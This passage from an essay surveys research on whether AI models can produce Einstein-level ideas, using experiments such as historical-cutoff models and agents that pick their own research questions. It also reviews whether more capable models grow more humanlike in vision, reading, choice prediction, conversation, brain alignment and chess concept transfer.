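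Researchers have begun to build models that could be tested this way. A group at the University of Zurich trained one called Ranke-4B on text up to 1913, and another project, talkie, used English text from before 1931. These models have 4 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and there is far less digitised text from before 1911 than modern text. If a small historical model failed to discover relativity, it would most likely be because it wasn't very capable. A fairer experiment would include a second model of the same size, trained on an equal amount of modern text. If that one couldn't do university physics even with textbooks in its training data, we could learn almost nothing about insight from the first model's failure.

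Even a capable model might fail for the same reason that nearly every physicist of 1911 did. One failure would show only that the model didn't match Einstein on that attempt. Showing that such a model can't have great ideas at all would take many attempts at many different discoveries.

Success would be much more informative, provided the model had not been given the answer. A scanned textbook from 1890 may include an introduction written in 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Later knowledge can also get in after the main training. If a modern chatbot writes the examples that teach the historical model to answer questions, those examples may contain assumptions that nobody held in 1911. Epoch's test had a related problem, since the answer got into the newest models' training data before the report was finished.

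The person running the test also gives the model hints. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity tells the model which of hundreds of open problems to work on, and that this problem has a solution. The cut-off year of the training data matters too. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, and had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall wouldn't feel their own weight. A model trained on material up to 1911 would start with these ideas, and so have much less to discover than one with a cut-off of 1904.

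Researchers could also unintentionally do the judging for the model. Suppose a historical model writes a million theories of gravity and a physicist finds general relativity among them. The model has produced the idea in some sense, but only the physicist could pick it out, and only because Einstein had already found it. To reproduce what Einstein did, the model would have to choose that theory itself and defend it against the others.

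If a model trained on text up to 1911 produced general relativity, it could check the theory against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory can explain. The unexplained part is only about a hundredth of a degree per century, and general relativity accounts for it without any adjustable parameters. Natural selection would be a harder test, because Darwin had no single number to match. He had to judge that many different facts about finches, fossils and pigeons made more sense when explained together.

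### Choosing the question

Einstein also chose his problem, whereas in all the experiments above, people chose the problem for the model or at least narrowed it down to a topic. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that received only a one- or two-sentence description of a research area and had to find its own question. It produced five complete papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The study concludes that autonomous agents now most need to improve at forming questions that matter.

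AI reviewers aren't the best judges of this, and nobody had compared their verdicts with people's decisions on the same papers. Still, the result agrees with what some mathematicians expect. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British academy's view that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas, even as AI does more of the technical work. The part about key ideas may already be out of date, given those Claude contributed to the Riemann proof in November, but the part about identifying questions has held up better, since people had posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859.

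Training a model to choose good questions is hard because the reward comes late. A model can have a proof checked within minutes, but whether a question was worth asking may depend on what other people do with the answer over the next twenty years.

### Having ideas or recognising them

These studies seem to show that models have plenty of ideas but can't tell which ones are good. Experts rated the ideas from Si's model as more novel than those of their own colleagues, and the ideas did badly only when people tried them. Kirgis's agents started with the same hypotheses as the human authors but abandoned them on weak evidence.

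But about 95 per cent of the 4,000 ideas per topic were near-duplicates, and Sol's invention was mostly a copy of earlier methods. Studies that compare ideas one at a time can miss this narrowness, so *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of models' ideas with the range in human papers.

The AI reviews in the Kirgis experiment are the hardest evidence to interpret. The reviewers repeatedly rejected both papers, which were bad, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. They also listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. *Measuring the Gap* cites earlier work that found a similar weakness in AI reviewers, which focused on technical correctness and paid too little attention to novelty.

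People aren't reliable judges of new research either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results suggested that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Human science works anyway, partly because a researcher who believes in a rejected idea can work on it for another year, and others can try it themselves. The agents didn't persist with rejected ideas in this way, and they had no colleagues who could.

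In practice, judging an idea and having the next one may be parts of the same skill, because someone who understands exactly why an experiment failed has usually learned something about what to try instead. One copy of Claude did this while working on the zeta function, when its instructions led nowhere. It could work out what had gone wrong, whereas an agent with a disappointing score on a small dataset can't easily tell whether the idea or the experiment is at fault.

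One way to separate the two would be to give agents an expert's honest verdict at every stage. If their papers then became good, judgement would have been what they lacked. The AI reviews roughly tested this, and the agents mostly responded with caveats. That suggests better judgement alone wouldn't have been enough, and that the agents were also short of other ideas to try.

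## Whether more capable systems are more humanlike

More capable AI agents might learn to work as good scientists do, or they might succeed by methods that no scientist could use.

### Reasons to expect convergence or divergence

Language models learn from what people write, so they pick up human concepts, methods and mistakes along with the facts. A model that predicts this writing better should capture all of these more accurately, including the errors that a certain kind of writer tends to make.

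People and machines also have the same world to learn about. Anything that predicts eclipses well has to keep track of the sun, the moon and the earth, whether it uses a brain or a network. Some problems may also have only a few good solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a single lens, because a lens is a good way to form an image. But insects see well enough with hundreds of tiny facets, so two systems can both work well without working alike.

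Companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots humanlike, because customers enjoy talking to something personable. This incentive probably affects a model's manner more than its reasoning. For example, a chatbot can write "Hmm, let me think" before an answer it reaches in a way no person would.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only results pushes models away from human habits. A proof checker gives the same reward to a short argument that a mathematician would enjoy and a dull one that works through ten thousand cases. A model begins this training with human habits, but the training doesn't reinforce the ones that don't help earn rewards.

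Many of those habits exist because human minds are limited. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they draw diagrams, look for analogies and prefer short arguments. A model needs these less if it can remember much of the literature and write as much as Claude did on the zeta function. A thousand copies of one model can also work together, and no human team has that many members with exactly the same education.

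Models have no body or lifetime either. Einstein recalled that at sixteen he imagined chasing a beam of light, and he knew from experience what it is like to run after something. A model learns about running mainly from descriptions. Lacking bodily experience seems a bigger handicap in writing novels than in number theory.

These pressures affect different abilities, so a model could become more humanlike in conversation and less humanlike in mathematics. Researchers have measured several kinds of resemblance to humans, and the results differ in roughly this way.

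### Vision

The first strong evidence that AI systems can become more accurate without becoming more humanlike came from networks that recognise objects in photographs. For years, the more accurate networks also matched people and monkeys more closely. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, checked whether this was still true. In an online game, people had marked the parts of nearly 200,000 pictures that they thought mattered for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. The researchers calculated which parts most affected the decisions of 84 networks and compared them with the parts people had marked.

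On a scale where 100 per cent is the level of agreement between groups of people, the network closest to people scored 38 per cent. The most accurate network labelled 85.8 per cent of the test pictures correctly but scored 22 per cent on this scale, the same as a much older design that labelled 63 per cent correctly. Only half of the networks scored higher than an average human map, which is the same for every picture and mostly marks the middle.

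In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks with recordings from the part of monkeys' brains that responds to objects, and found a similar reversal. The match improved as networks became more accurate, up to about 70 per cent on a standard set of pictures, and then declined. A 2023 network was more accurate than people but matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a 2019 network did. Some accurate networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which people mostly ignore.

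However, a network doesn't have to be less humanlike to be highly accurate. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the human maps while learning to label the pictures, and these networks became both more accurate and more humanlike. Ordinary training rewards only the right label, so a network can reach it by a different method from the one people use.

The result can also depend on which kind of resemblance researchers measure. If a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people nearly always call it a cat. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) puts the human preference for shape over texture at 96 per cent, but points out that a network could match this figure while answering nonsense on most of the pictures. A stricter measure asks whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same pictures:

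*κ* = (actual agreement − agreement by chance)/(1 − agreement by chance)

If both are right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of the pictures. If they actually do so on 91 per cent, *κ* is 0.5.

More recent models still differ from people in simple ways. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared how people and 162 image-text models match colours to 100 words. Many models differed more from people than people differed from one another.

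### Reading

People read unexpected words more slowly. If a language model anticipates words as people do, its surprisal for each word should help predict how long readers spend on it. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested this with 17 models from three families, using reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much adding a model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every family, the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

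Larger models predict names and uncommon nouns more easily than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model predicts *Tupelo*, while many readers don't know the answer or have forgotten it. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, but some models train on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also have near-perfect access to earlier text, so when a long passage appears twice, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, while people do much worse. Letting a model use only the last few words makes its predictions more like a reader's.

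This may be weak evidence that models become less humanlike as they improve, because reading times may reveal little about thinking. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, point out that the eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. Reading speed may therefore depend mostly on how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it.

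Michaelov and Levy found that models matched reading times best at the point in training when their predictions were closest to these simple counts. This fits Oh's earlier finding in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) that the match peaks after about two billion tokens of training. If this explanation is right, better models are becoming a worse match for quick, habitual eye movements, which probably have little to do with insight.

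The effect also depends on the type of text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text. Larger models were better at predicting how people read a detective novel, but for news reports and encyclopedia-style passages, predictions got worse beyond a certain model size.

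### Predicting what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a humanlike model called Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including memory tests and gambling games. They then tested whether it could predict the choices of people whose choices were not in the training data.

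Centaur gave a typical human choice a probability of about 64 per cent (an average penalty of 0.44), compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama (0.58) and 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task (0.56). Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did when a familiar game about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and on logic problems, which its extra training had left out.

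But predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. If a player chooses the left of two slot machines 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 45 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. Yet a program that played the game by this rule would never change machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. They let it play on its own with a slot machine that paid out 80 per cent of the time and then, without warning, only 20 per cent. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing that machine after the change. It also made many more mistakes than people in a card-sorting test with changing rules. In another gambling game, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored its options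 to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't adjust to the number of turns left.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. Other critics suspected that it only continued patterns in people's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with smaller versions of their own. When they hid what participants saw and the feedback participants received, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The models were therefore using the content of the tasks, though this doesn't show that they used it as people do.

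Model size made little difference on experiments like those in the training data. Across eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the average penalties differed by at most 0.028. On new experiments they differed by 0.244, and the largest model in each family did best. This supports the argument for convergence, since more capable models seem to learn something about people that carries over to unfamiliar situations.

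### What post-training does to the resemblance

Psych-201, a newer collection, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it to compare base models with their post-trained versions. Each new generation of base models predicted people's responses better, but post-training almost always made a model's predictions worse.

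The damage also grew from one generation to the next. The researchers measured it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For Qwen models, the average gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Even that is modest, since psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small.

The gap was largest for reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Learning to predict text and learning to earn rewards can both make a model more capable, but the first seems to make it more humanlike and the second less.

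In these experiments, resembling people mostly means resembling typical participants, so a model can score as less humanlike by becoming more like the best ones. Suppose 20 per cent of people find the right answer to a yes-or-no puzzle. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 20 per cent gets an average penalty of 0.5, the lowest possible. A model that gives it 99 per cent gets about 3.7, because it is nearly certain of an answer that most people miss. The answers of a person who solved every puzzle would also predict the other participants' choices poorly.

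Binz and colleagues used the participant details in Psych-201 to test whether models can imitate individuals. They gave models a participant's age, education, nationality and questionnaire answers, but this hardly improved predictions of that person's choices. The result is discouraging for Sutskever's idea of asking a model what an exceptional person would do. But such details describe a person only crudely, and a scientist's collected papers would give a model far more information.

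### Conversation

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions.

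A few lines of instructions changed GPT-4.5's manner without changing what it could do, so the result is weak evidence about how it thinks. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judges thought a witness was human because it "made an error". A very capable model would therefore have to hide some of its knowledge to pass the test.

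Newer models' answers are harder to tell apart from human ones. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people and models to explain characters' behaviour in short stories, then showed more than 3,800 judges pairs of answers, one human and one AI. On a scale where zero means guessing, the judges' ability to pick out the AI answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. Their ability to pick out the human answer, when asked to do that instead, fell from 1.10 to 0.27.

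But a simple statistical program that looked at features such as typing errors and punctuation could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-5 was also better than people at telling the two apart. The models had become more humanlike, but they succeeded partly because people overlooked the remaining differences.

In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected a Turing test in Finnish to be harder for a model, but judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Models are easier to detect in speech, where people classified conversations correctly about 73 per cent of the time, according to *Human or Machine?* (2026).

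Imitating a particular person is a different problem from passing as human. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a model ten years of one researcher's messages and had friends and colleagues try to tell the two apart. These judges identified the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to tell whether they were doing better than guessing.

### Shared representations

A system could also resemble people in how it represents the world internally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of reality.

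Huh and colleagues tested this on pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. More capable language models overlapped more with vision networks, though the language models had trained only on text. But even the best matches scored about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that was a strong match obscured by noise or a weak one.

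*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) gives further support. When language models were prompted to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described, larger models matched vision and audio networks more closely than smaller ones did. But networks can become more similar to one another without becoming more humanlike. If several accurate vision networks all learn to use the background of a photograph, they may agree with one another and still differ from a human viewer.

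A comparison with human brains is therefore more informative. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with human brains during a creative task. The researchers used brain scans of 170 people doing the Alternative Uses Task, with objects such as a kite, and gave the same instructions to models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

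The researchers compared patterns of similarity because there is no direct way to match a brain region with a number inside a network. If someone's brain responds similarly to a kite and an umbrella but quite differently to a brick, a matching model should also represent the kite and umbrella as similar and the brick as different. For a person who saw 23 objects, this gives 253 pairs to compare. The main results concern the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active when people imagine things or let their minds wander.

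Larger models matched this network more closely (a correlation of 0.55), as did models that scored higher on the task (0.52). These results come from the prompt stage, when a model had read the instructions but had not yet written anything. Both correlations weakened after the models had generated their responses.

Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that models of all sizes may give similar answers, or that larger models' answers may differ more from people's in length and structure. Mixing model families may also have hidden the link, since it remained within the one family they examined separately.

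The correlations with model size and score didn't appear when people listed an object's ordinary properties, or in brain regions that control movement and process touch, which suggests they are related to creative thinking. But the overall similarity between models and brains was usually about as strong in the ordinary task as in the creative one. The two correlations also came from different ways of summarising a model's activity, and each was weaker under the other method. These results are better evidence that larger models organise ideas about objects somewhat as people do than that they create new ideas in the same way.

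The type of post-training also mattered. While generating responses, a small Llama model trained to be more creative still matched the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas. A version trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning was negatively aligned with that activity. The models that proved famous conjectures in 2026 are far stronger than either of these and had much more training in reasoning. If the pattern holds for them, they made their discoveries while becoming less like creative people in this respect.

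### Learning from an unhuman player

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning anything from people. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

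Researchers compared the internal activity of AlphaZero's network during its preferred line of play with the activity during worse lines it had considered. They treated any consistent difference as a possible concept. They then tested whether another network could learn the concept from example positions and use it to choose better moves in new ones. Of the concepts that passed, they kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

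Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, so they had to work them out from examples.

The study had only four players, so it can't show how much people can learn in this way, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. It also can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond human understanding, because the researchers had removed the ones that were hard to teach. Still, it is good evidence that people can learn some ideas from a system that found them without any human examples. Go players similarly learned from move 37, and mathematicians are now trying to learn from the Riemann proof.

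### Whether great ideas require humanlike thinking

AI systems seem to become more humanlike as they become more creative, as long as they are learning from people. Better base models predict human choices more accurately, and larger models represent objects more as people do. Once a system learns from results, it can become more creative without becoming more humanlike. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is the extreme case. The models that now prove theorems begin with human text, and their finished arguments can look very human, as the unit distance proof did, partly because they build on human mathematics.

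Great human thinkers have reached the same idea by different methods. In November 1915, while Einstein was finishing general relativity, the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at essentially the same equations. Hilbert relied on Einstein's earlier work but used a more formal method, while Einstein had spent years on physical thought experiments, such as imagining a person in free fall. If a machine found those equations by a third method, they would predict Mercury's orbit just as well.

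Humanlike thinking is probably more useful when people decide what counts as a good idea. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, questioned six models on 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 as important. They gave weight to novelty, as people do, but little to brand names, fashion or mass appeal. Across 1,103 ideas, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of trained human judges. Adding information about a product's market and reputation significantly changed people's ratings of its creativity but hardly changed the models' ratings.

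A judge less interested in fashion might be less useful to a publisher who wants to know which novel will sell, but more useful in science, where it might have noticed Mendel's paper sooner. A novelist, however, has to know what will move or bore a reader, and no external test can replace those reactions. A model could learn to anticipate them by predicting people, but post-training currently tends to weaken that ability.
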